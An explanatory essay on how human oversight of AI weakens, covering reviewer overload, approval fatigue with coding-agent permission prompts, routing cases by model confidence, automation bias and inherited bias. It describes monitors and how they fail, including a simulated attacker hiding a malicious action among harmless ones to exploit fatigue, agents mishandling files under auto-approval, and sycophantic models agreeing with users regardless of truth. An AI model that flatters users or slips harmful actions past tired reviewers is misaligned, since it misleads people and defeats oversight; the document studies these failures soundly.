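Software development provides unusually detailed records of work growing faster than people can review it. Programmers usually submit work as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer decided in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025, based on the 564 developers with at least three active months. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

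The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The effect on human review was large:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number that people commented on still rose by about two-thirds. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

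Yet the usual signs of trouble did not appear. He and colleagues describe the merge rate, the share of pull requests the company accepted, as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of reverts, pull requests that undid an earlier change, also fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

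These figures do not show how much the lost human review was worth. Lenient review keeps the merge rate high, and faulty changes are reverted only when somebody notices the fault and decides to undo the change. A security hole that nobody has found affects neither rate. The results are consistent with people never having caught many faults, with AI reviewers now catching as many as people did, and with faults accumulating unnoticed. He and colleagues claim only that the results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality. To measure the catch rate, the company would have had to plant faults in pull requests and count how many its reviewers caught.

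The fall in comments is also weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, since a competent reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to say. When people did review AI-written changes, they left about 9% more comments than on other changes of similar size by the same author, and the AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. The company was also a favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories. Even so, the study shows that a company can double its output, meet its target and see stable quality figures while people examine a much smaller share of the work.

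### Approval fatigue

Coding agents write code and run commands, and many ask the user's permission before they act. Mitchell and colleagues call it "approval fatigue" when repeated prompts lead users to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Each prompt also interrupts the user, who is usually trying to finish a task of their own.

An experiment by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, suggests that the problem is severe. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

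Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Part of the fall from 17% to 5% may also have occurred because people who click quickly get through more prompts, and so would make up more of the group still being tested after 50. The post gives no figure for how many safe commands the automated check blocked by mistake, so readers can't weigh those mistakes against the higher catch rate. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% for an obviously dangerous command is very low, and the decline over a session is what we would expect from Mackworth's experiment.

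Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. That rate alone is little evidence that they approve without thinking, because most commands are harmless. A more useful comparison is with the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, 39% of which users reject. Plans come up less often than prompts and give users something to judge, so people who click through prompts may still exercise judgement elsewhere.

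Many users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the action was approved automatically, a setting some users had chosen to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically showing a command but not its effect on the user's files, so closer attention would not have helped much. Because the analysis covers only reported failures, it cannot show how often automatic approval works well.

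Developers who carefully review an AI agent's code don't seem to take the same care when approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 202 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The careful reviewers may have decided that code deserved their limited attention more than commands did.

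Experienced users approve fewer steps individually but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a report on an earlier Anthropic study. They may have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble, which is a sensible use of limited attention. But this depends on noticing the trouble, and people get worse at that the longer they watch. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

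If one person supervises ten agents that each ask for 60 approvals a day, the load matches that of the benefits office. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster and in greater volume than their overseers can follow. They warn that it may set in long before any visible failure. They recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when it is exceeded, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding staff. They also propose comparing what reviewers catch under their normal load with what careful reviewers find in the same cases when they have ample time. The difference estimates how many errors reviewers miss because of their workload. The report offers an analytical framework and does not test these measures.

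If reviewers tire, sending them more cases can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of actions, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. With the limit set at 25 actions, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw everything, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. No people took part and the result follows from the assumed decline, so the simulation shows what fatigue could do but not how quickly real reviewers tire.

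### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

The best remedy for most organisations is to let the model decide the cases where its confidence score is high and send the rest to people. Suppose the office's model decides 480 files a day without review and gets 0.5% of them wrong, which is two or three errors. The other 120 files go to the reviewers and contain the remaining 46 or so errors. The reviewers catch three-quarters of these and miss about 11. About 14 errors then take effect each day instead of 41, with the same four reviewers working the same hours.

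The reviewers' task also becomes easier, because more than a third of the recommendations they see are now wrong. To improve accuracy, they need to be only about 1.6 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, compared with 11.5 times when they see a random selection. Even the students and online participants in the Wharton experiments would have met the lower standard when they had rewards and feedback.

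All of this depends on the model having low confidence when it is wrong. If *e* is the error rate among the 480 files that the model settles without review, the number of errors that take effect is 12 + 360*e*. Reviewers would miss 12 errors even if they checked every file, and the other 360*e* are errors they would have caught if they had checked those 480.

| Error rate among the settled files | Errors that take effect per day |
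|---|---|
| 0.5% | 14 |
| 2% | 19 |
| 4% | 26 |
| 8% | 41 |
| 10% | 48 |

At 8%, the model's confidence doesn't help identify errors, so the office does no better than it would with a random sample. At 10%, every error is in a file that the model rated with high confidence, and all 120 recommendations the reviewers check that day are correct. Something close to this could happen after the housing rules change, because a model trained on the old rules may apply them with as much confidence as before.

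Systems with nearly the same overall accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer who compared only accuracy could end up with a third more review work. Routing may also fail altogether on hard cases. On the deliberately difficult commands in Turan's tests, the AI that scored risk could stop every dangerous action only by also sending nearly every safe one to people for review.

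Routing also means that reviewers decide only 120 cases. Any human agency over the other 480 lies with whoever sets the confidence threshold. If the threshold is a supplier's default that nobody in the office has examined, no one there has agency over four-fifths of the decisions.

Whoever governs the rule needs to see some of the cases it exempts from review. If reviewers check 20 randomly chosen settled files a day, they will cover about 400 in a month. They would find one or two errors at an error rate of 0.5% and about 24 at 8%, so even this small sample would expose a serious failure. However, 20 doubtful files a day would then go unchecked, and about six more errors would take effect. A fifth reviewer, who could check 30 files a day, would allow the team to check the sample without skipping those doubtful files.

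Confidence should not be the only reason to send a case to a person. Reid and colleagues would also keep human review for actions that are novel, irreversible or high in impact. For the office, these would include every refusal and stopped payment. Four reviewers can check all of these cases only if the cases make up no more than a fifth of the total, and at a fifth the reviewers would have no time left for doubtful approvals. Armed forces have the same problem when a system proposes more targets in a day than their analysts can examine.

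### The comparison with audit and customs

Auditors do not read every invoice and customs officers do not open every container, yet few people would say they have control in name only. It may therefore seem unfair to demand that a person review every recommendation an AI system makes.

The comparison holds for control of the whole system. An auditor who finds errors in a sample can test more transactions and, if necessary, refuse to approve the accounts. The benefits office can do the equivalent if its reviewers choose files at random, check them properly and have the power to suspend the model when they find too many errors. Reviewing a small sample this way gives people more control than 600 hurried approvals.

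But customs inspections work partly by deterrence, because an importer who may face a search and a fine has a reason to declare goods honestly. The chance of being checked does not make a model's recommendations more accurate, so reviewing a sample of them helps only if people act on the errors they find.

Audit also has a different purpose. An auditor checks whether the accounts as a whole are materially wrong and can tolerate small errors in individual entries, but a low average error rate doesn't help a claimant whom the office wrongly refuses. If the law or the office promises that a person will decide each claim, reviewing a sample is not enough. The office must hire more reviewers, accept fewer recommendations a day or stop making the promise. Without such a promise, sampling and routing are legitimate, but the log should record the 480 unreviewed decisions as automated so that a refused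 claimant knows whether a person looked at her file.

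## Bias: how people follow the machine and take over its errors

Even a reviewer with one file and a whole day to read it can decide badly if she gives the model's advice too much or too little weight. Bias can also start in the model. If the model is systematically too harsh on one group of claimants, reviewers who use it may become too harsh on that group too, and may stay that way after the office stops using the model.

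### Errors of commission and omission

A person makes an error of commission by acting on a machine's wrong advice. For example, a model might recommend refusing a claim because it has counted a child's savings as the parent's income, and the reviewer refuses it even though the bank statements in the file show the mistake. In an error of omission, the person does nothing because the machine gave no alert. If the model usually flags claimants who qualify for a disability supplement but misses one, a reviewer who relies on the flags will not look for the medical letter.

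Automation bias covers both errors. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring advice, quotes the standard definition, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or rule of thumb, is roughly that if the machine flags no problem, there is none. Omissions are harder to find afterwards because a log of accepted and rejected recommendations has no entry for one the model should have made. To test for them, an office would have to remove correct alerts from some files and see who still notices the problem.

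*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) tested whether people make both errors when they use software that warns clinicians about prescribing mistakes. Participants overlooked mistakes that the software had not flagged, and they also acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Harder tasks and interruptions did not make either error more common, although the researchers had expected them to. But correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors. Switching the software off would therefore cause more errors than it prevented.

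Expertise does not reliably protect people from accepting a machine's errors. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary heart drugs and blood thinners. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses.

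### Anchoring and complacency

People who see a figure before making their own estimate tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose a model estimates a claimant's monthly income at £1,400, but the documents support £1,000. A reviewer who works from the documents alone will probably end up near £1,000. If she starts from £1,400, she looks for reasons to lower it, finds a few and stops at £1,250. She has corrected part of the model's error, but the claimant still loses money because the figure is £250 too high.

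In the 2023 experiment on time pressure described earlier, people overrelied more on advice that they saw at the start. Anchoring could explain this result, but so could people not bothering to form their own answer when one is already on the screen.

Complacent operators stop watching for errors because the system has seldom made any. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and at the end of a shift. It adds that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. In the benefits office, the files most at risk would be those marked "no action needed".

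An automated system's good record can make people worse at catching its errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly highly accurate than when its accuracy varied between high and low.

Besides the low-prevalence effect, one reason is that checking takes the same effort every time but helps only when the advice is wrong. With a 99% accurate model, a reviewer who catches three-quarters of the errors goes almost 27 hours between catches, and in that time she gets no reward for checking and no penalty for skipping a file. She also gets fewer reminders that the model can fail than she would if it made mistakes more often.

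Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The comparison in the review supports a slightly narrower claim, because the two kinds of automation differed in consistency as well as accuracy. If consistency is what makes people less watchful, an office can keep its accurate model and deliberately insert errors to remind people that the model can be wrong.

More automation bias also doesn't necessarily lead to more wrong decisions. If reviewers catch 75% of the errors made by a model that is 92% accurate, 2% of files still end up wrong, but if they catch none of the errors made by a 99% accurate model, only 1% do. An organisation that cares only about average accuracy should prefer the second arrangement, even though its reviewers aren't deciding anything and won't notice when the housing rules change and the model starts making more errors.

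### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

The most direct evidence on military operators comes from an experiment that Kahn and colleagues ran in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from a 2022 survey of nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the last five, which were harder, one of the features could be completely hidden, so participants could not verify the answer by looking.

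In each round, participants answered and then usually received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random. It was labeled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and this source was described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In a control condition, they received no advice and could not change their answer.

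The main results cover the easier rounds with advice from the AI.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The first two rows show how often people followed wrong advice, but with different denominators. The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The statistical model includes only the rounds with wrong advice, about half of the total, so its rates are roughly twice as high. The second row is therefore the better measure of how often people follow the AI when it is wrong. The gap between the groups remains after the model adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge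 of and attitudes to AI.

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to wrong advice gave up a right one. The public had fewer right answers to give up, which makes the gap more striking. During practice, they identified 52% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, while the cadets identified 77%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, which may explain part of the public's higher switching rate, although practice scores did not predict switching in the statistical model.

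Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better calibrated. The cadets did know more about AI, but in the statistical model neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. The difference could come from the cadets' training, the academy's selection of applicants or the three years between the surveys, during which ChatGPT appeared. On the timing, they reply that recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little, which is plausible but untested.

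The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas the public hardly responded to this description. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of justified confidence. Trusting tested systems more would be a good habit with real systems, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so it could not help the cadets choose which advice to reject.

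Kahn and colleagues' 45% figure for algorithm aversion covers every case in which someone did not follow correct advice. They acknowledge that a person may stick with an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the machine. If half of the advice was correct, 45% of all rounds is about 90% of the rounds with correct advice, and people could hardly have rejected good advice that often. The figure probably includes the many rounds in which the first answer already matched the advice. It therefore cannot be used as a wrongful override rate, and it does not show that people reject good advice more often than they follow bad advice.

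Participants could revise only after receiving advice, so the experiment also could not measure errors of omission, such as when an air defence crew ignores a plane because no alarm has sounded.

### Correct output rejected

Kahn and colleagues cite the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by the *Vincennes* in 1988 as a case of algorithm aversion. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system, which combines data from radar and other sensors, had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. Under extreme stress, the crew rejected this identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

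The case meets the definition of aversion because the machine was right and the people did not follow it, but the crew may not have distrusted the machine. People who expect an attack may misread a display, or hear from a colleague that an aircraft is descending and never check the display themselves. Telling such a crew to trust the computer more would help only if they knew what it was showing. Requiring someone to read the altitude aloud before firing might have helped more.

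Aversion and automation bias also call for opposite corrections. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had accepted a wrong classification. An order to trust the machine would have helped on the *Vincennes* but made no difference to the Patriot crew, who already trusted it. An order to doubt the machine would have helped only the Patriot crew. Both crews needed a way to tell whether the machine was right on that occasion.

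Some researchers regard aversion as the larger problem, and they have a strong case. In the benefits office, reviewers who reject one in ten correct recommendations spoil 55 decisions a day, while reviewers who catch none of the model's errors let 48 through. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also supports this view, since adding a person to a stronger AI lowered performance. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, discussed below, notes that seeing a system fail early can leave people too reluctant to use it.

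That case is convincing if the aim is average accuracy and the model is better than its reviewers. It is weaker when the reviewer is there as a safeguard, because a reviewer who always follows the model catches none of its errors. Reviewers' wrongful overrides are also scattered across the files, whereas a model's mistake about lodgers harms every lodger.

A reviewer who rejects everything a computer produces has stopped exercising agency, and so has one who accepts everything, because neither is deciding. Reducing one habit does not automatically reduce the other.

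### When the model's bias becomes the reviewer's

The machine errors discussed so far could have been random. A systematic error is more dangerous because the person may reproduce the pattern without noticing it.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with hiring decisions in *No Thoughts Just AI*. In each scenario, participants read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three candidates to interview. All the candidates were men. Four were similarly qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, as an attention check. Names and membership of student or ethnic associations signalled race. The 16 occupations ranged from housekeeper to computer systems analyst.

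Each participant first completed a scenario without AI. They then saw three sets of simulated recommendations in random order, one neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The moderate bias either imitated or reversed the preferences that the researchers had measured when three real language models ranked résumés. In the severe condition, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. After excluding failed attention checks and trials with an error in the recommendations, the researchers analysed 1,526 scenarios from 528 people.

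Participants had to pick three people, which forced them to favour one group by two to one. For high-status jobs, the model of their choices gives these results.

| AI recommendations | Choices with a White majority |
|---|---|
| None | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 48.8% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75.0% |
| Moderately favour non-White candidates | 25.0% |
| Severely favour White candidates | 90.4% |
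| Severely favour non-White candidates | 9.3% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices did not differ significantly from its own. Severe bias moved people almost equally far whether it went with or against common stereotypes, which is evidence against the idea that the AI merely gave them an excuse to act on their own prejudices.

Each choice gives two interview places to one group and one to the other, so non-White candidates still get some interviews when most choices have a White majority. If neither group is favoured, each qualified candidate has about a 75% chance of an interview. When 90.4% of the choices have a White majority, the chance rises to about 95% for a qualified White candidate and falls to about 55% for an equally qualified non-White candidate, a large loss of about 20 percentage points.

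In each scenario the candidates were about equally good, so the AI's recommendation was a reasonable tie-breaker for a participant who didn't know that it depended on race. The discrimination appears only when someone adds up the choices, and a reviewer who sees four scenarios cannot do that. In a real company, only someone with the data on all the hires could.

Recognising bad advice did not fully protect people either. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI severely favoured non-White candidates. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) argue in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that laws requiring a human in the loop do not address this kind of influence. The experiment supports their argument to the extent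 that real recruiters behave like online participants with four minutes and nothing at stake. Recruiters who will work with the person they hire may read more carefully, but they too have many résumés that look equally good.

### Errors that outlast the model

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether switching off a biased model is enough to stop people from repeating its errors.

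Participants imagined diagnosing an invented disease from images of tissue with dark and light cells. For half of them, more dark cells than light meant that the patient had the disease, and for the other half, more light cells than dark did. An AI labelled each of 60 images "positive" or "negative". It was right on 50 and wrong on the ten images in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light. People working without the AI found these ten only slightly harder than the rest.

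In the first experiment, with 169 students, people with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten images, compared with 0.7 for people without it. In the second, 199 participants recruited online did the same task, then classified more images, this time all without AI. While the AI was on, its users got 35% of the critical images wrong, compared with 6% for the others. After it was removed, they still got 18% wrong, compared with 5%. They also leaned towards the AI's mistake on new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer.

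The third experiment varied the order in which people worked with and without the AI. Those who started with the AI made errors on 37% of the critical images and then on 33% without it, which was not a significant improvement. Those who started alone made errors on 7%, and this rose to 37% as soon as the AI began to advise them. Successful practice on forty images without the AI had not visibly protected them. Yet about 81% of participants in this experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

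Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for why the bias persisted. People may have learned a wrong rule from the AI, or they may have stopped examining the images and needed time to start again. The bias on ambiguous images fits the first explanation better, since careful examination could not have settled those cases. The experiments measured persistence over one short session, with an invented disease and no feedback about the right answers, so they do not show how long an experienced clinician would keep a bias that contradicted years of training.

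At the benefits office, a claimant who appeals against a refusal may not get an independent review, even if the office calls it one and the second reviewer does not see the model's recommendation. If she has worked with the same model for the past year, she may have learned to make its mistake about lodgers herself. A reviewer who has never used the model would be a better choice, if the office still employs one.

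### How small biases grow

Models learn many of their biases from people, so bias can pass from people to models and back again. Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced one such loop from start to finish in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

Fifty people each looked at 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition model on those answers, and it classified 65% of new arrays as more sad.

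The growth from 53% to 65% follows from how such models learn. A model tries to predict the label that people gave. If people label consistently, the faces themselves predict the label well and the model has little use for anything else. If the labels are noisy, the faces tell it less, and it does better by leaning towards whichever label is more common. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training models on labels that they had altered themselves:

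| Labels used for training | Bias in the labels | Bias in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, apart from a slight bias | 3 points | 3 points |
| The participants' own answers | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random, with a slight bias | 3 points | 50 points |

In the last case, the labels had no connection to the faces, and the model classified every array as sad. Like the rats with the green light, it always chose the more common option.

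Next, a new group of people worked with the biased model. In each trial they gave their own answer, saw the model's and could then change theirs. They changed it in about a third of the trials in which the two disagreed. More importantly, the answers they gave before seeing the model's also drifted. At the start they showed no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time, but by the last block of trials this had risen to 61%.

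When Glickman and Sharot replaced the model with people, the bias did not grow. People who had studied other people's answers chose "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more than the first group, and those who then worked with their answers did not become more biased over time. When the researchers presented the model's answers as a person's, participants' bias grew, but less than when they knew the answers came from an AI. Both the model's stronger, steadier bias and people's beliefs about AI seem to matter. People who worked with an accurate model, by contrast, became more accurate.

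The experiment traced bias from people to a model to other people. It did not include training a second model on the second group's answers, so we can't assume that the bias would keep growing at the same rate. But the benefits office could easily repeat the cycle. Its past decisions are probably noisy, because caseworkers disagreed about the rules on lodgers, and perhaps slightly harsh. A model trained on them could be much harsher. If the office then retrains the model every year on its reviewers' decisions, it will treat their agreement with the model as new evidence that the model is right. Training on a smaller set of cases that experts have decided carefully, without the model, would break the cycle and reduce the noise that makes biases grow.

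### Models that agree with their users

A conversational model can also reinforce a user's own error. Developers and researchers call a model sycophantic if it tends to agree with its users whether or not they are right. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found sycophantic responses across leading models. These responses made people trust, prefer and depend on the AI more, and made them less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. The study concerned personal disputes rather than professional decisions, but agreement can mislead people in the same way in both.

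Agreement is evidence only if the adviser would have been less likely to agree with a mistake. Suppose a reviewer is right about 80% of difficult files. She asks an adviser who works independently and is right 90% of the time. If the adviser agrees, the chance that she is right rises to

(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 97%

Now suppose that she tells a sycophantic model what she thinks, and it agrees 95% of the time when she is right and 70% of the time when she is wrong. The chance that she is right after it agrees is

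(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 84%

She has learned almost nothing, but if she treats the model as an independent adviser, she will feel 97% sure. She is then less likely to reopen the file or ask a colleague. To an outsider, she and the machine seem to have reached the same conclusion separately.

False confidence can also arise without sycophancy. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

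### Remedies and the evidence for them

The obvious remedy for anchoring is for operators to record their own answer before they see the machine's. They can then compare the two, and the organisation can see when advice changed a right answer and when it corrected a wrong one. The West Point experiment used this order, and even among the public only about 18% of those given wrong advice switched to it. In the cognitive-surrender experiments, people could consult the chatbot before forming a view, and most of those who did followed its wrong answers. This difference is only weak evidence for the remedy, because the tasks were different and the West Point figure leaves out people who had already made the same mistake on their own. The 2023 time-pressure experiment is better evidence because it varied the order within a single task.

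Answering first does not stop people from learning a model's bias. Glickman and Sharot's participants gave their own answer on every trial, and those answers still drifted. Earlier practice without advice does not seem to help either. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, a whole phase of unaided work gave participants no protection once the advice began. The answer also has to stay hidden from the model. If the benefits office lets a conversational assistant read the reviewer's note before it responds, a sycophantic assistant may simply reword the note.

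Prompts that force reflection ask more of the operator. The software might require a reviewer to name the document that supports the recommendation, or to write down one reason why it could be wrong, before the "approve" button works. Opinions of these prompts differ. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concluded in 2017 that the measures tested up to then, including those meant to make clinicians verify the advice, had had little success. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, according to which the most effective designs are those that actively promote critical engagement and independent verification. The two can both be right if the earlier prompts told people to check and the better ones made checking part of the task. A prompt can certainly do harm if it applies to only one choice. Software that demands a written reason for every rejection and none for an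 approval makes agreement the easier option, and *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* reports that automation bias is especially pronounced where an interface encourages acceptance by default. (Whether it helps for the machine to explain itself is a question about opacity.)

Warning people takes less effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether warnings reduce inherited bias by repeating the tissue task with 175 students. They told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third nothing about its accuracy. While the AI was advising them, the first group got 13% of the critical images wrong, the second 20% and the third 29%. The three groups did equally well on the other images, so the warning had not made people reject good advice.

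The effect is real but smaller than these averages suggest. The group told "20% wrong" did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the assisted phase, when the uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more. The two wordings did not differ significantly in effect, so there is little basis for preferring one. After the AI was switched off, the informed groups still made fewer errors on average, but not significantly fewer. In later experiments, Vicente and Matute found that a general warning about errors and bias also reduced the bias people acquired, though those warned still made more errors with the AI's help than people who worked alone.

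The uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, at 22% when the true figure was about 17%, yet they followed its mistakes more than anyone else. Knowing how often a system fails is evidently not enough to stop people from following its errors. Telling them where it fails, for example "this model is often wrong about lodgers", would probably help more, but an organisation can do that only after it has found the pattern.

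The evidence for training is the weakest of all, although training is what organisations most often promise. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from military education, but cadets also differ in other ways that could explain them. In the hiring experiment, some participants took an implicit association test before they chose candidates. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Taking it first was associated with an increase of about 13% in choices that went against stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. *Check the box!* (2023), another experiment on choosing job applicants, compared people who learned that the system could make errors, people who were told that they were responsible for the decision, and a control group. In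 the first task, the group that knew about errors clicked on detailed information 22 times on average, compared with 12 times in the control group, and people reminded of their responsibility clicked about as often as the control group. Each group had only about 30 people and the results varied widely. The extra clicks suggest that people checked more, but they don't show that people chose better.

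On this evidence, the benefits office should start by having reviewers decide a random sample of files before they see the model's recommendation, and add a specific warning whenever the sample reveals a pattern. Both measures have some experimental support, and the office can use the sample to check whether either is working. It should also include some files whose right answer experts have settled without the model, because if reviewers have already taken over the model's errors, their first answers will agree with it and the sample alone won't reveal the problem. The main drawback is that reviewers spend the full 12 minutes on every file they decide before seeing the recommendation.

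## The black-box problem: advice whose reasons cannot be inspected

A reviewer with plenty of time, few files and no habit of favouring the AI may still be unable to tell whether its advice is sound. If she cannot inspect the reasons for that advice, she loses agency in the decision.

In *How the machine 'thinks'*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as credit scoring and fraud detection. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or government. The second is technical illiteracy, where only specialists can read the information. The third comes from the model itself, which may combine a huge number of learned numerical weights that match no concept a person would use. A summary of Burrell's paper on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) calls this third form a fundamental mismatch between how people and algorithms understand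 the world.

A benefits office could face three obstacles to inspecting an AI model's reasons, and each needs a different remedy. If the supplier refuses to say which data the model uses, the office can demand disclosure in the contract. If the supplier provides a technical manual that nobody in the office understands, a plain summary or a trained colleague would help. But if the model has billions of weights, a reviewer could not learn from them why it recommended refusing a particular claim, even if the supplier published every one. A buyer should ask which obstacle applies, because a supplier that wants to keep secrets can blame the model's complexity.

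Technical training that stops too early can make people rely too much on AI. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. In one, by Horowitz and Kahn, people who knew very little about AI tended to reject its advice, people with moderate knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and people with extensive knowledge struck the best balance. In another, by Dikmen and Burns, teaching non-experts about the subject of the decision made them rely less on the AI's wrong predictions. No experiment in the review compares the two kinds of training directly, but a caseworker may well gain more from a day of training on the housing rules than from a day on neural networks.

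### What a reviewer needs to know

Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, describes in a commentary for the Modern War Institute how his mother took a paperback to a till and was told it cost over a thousand dollars. When she said this was absurd, the cashier shrugged and pointed to the monitor. She could see the mistake without knowing how barcode scanners work, because she knew roughly what paperbacks cost.

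Most machine advice is harder to judge. Hawkins argues that people with enough expertise to audit a system's output rarely work alongside it, and that ordinary users could not follow its inner workings even if they had the time, so they give up trying to understand it and trust it instead. His anecdote suggests that an operator mainly needs to know whether a given output is right and when the system tends to be wrong, rather than how it works.

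Suppose the model recommends refusing a claim from a woman who works part-time and rents out a room. The model has counted the lodger's rent twice, once from the rental agreement and once from a bank statement, which pushes her calculated income over the limit. Her file has 40 pages, and the reviewer's screen shows only the word "refuse".

The reviewer doesn't know that income is the issue. It could equally be savings, residence or a missing form. She can accept the recommendation, or she can spend 12 minutes assessing the entire claim herself, which makes the recommendation useless to her. Even if she does that and concludes, contrary to the recommendation, that the office should pay, she can't tell whether the model made a mistake or used something on page 31 that she overlooked.

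Now suppose the screen also gives the claimant's monthly income as £1,450 and lists the three amounts that make it up, each with a page number. The reviewer opens two of the pages, sees the same £400 on both and rejects the recommendation in under two minutes. She still doesn't know how the model computes anything. A specific warning about lodgers' rent would also help her.

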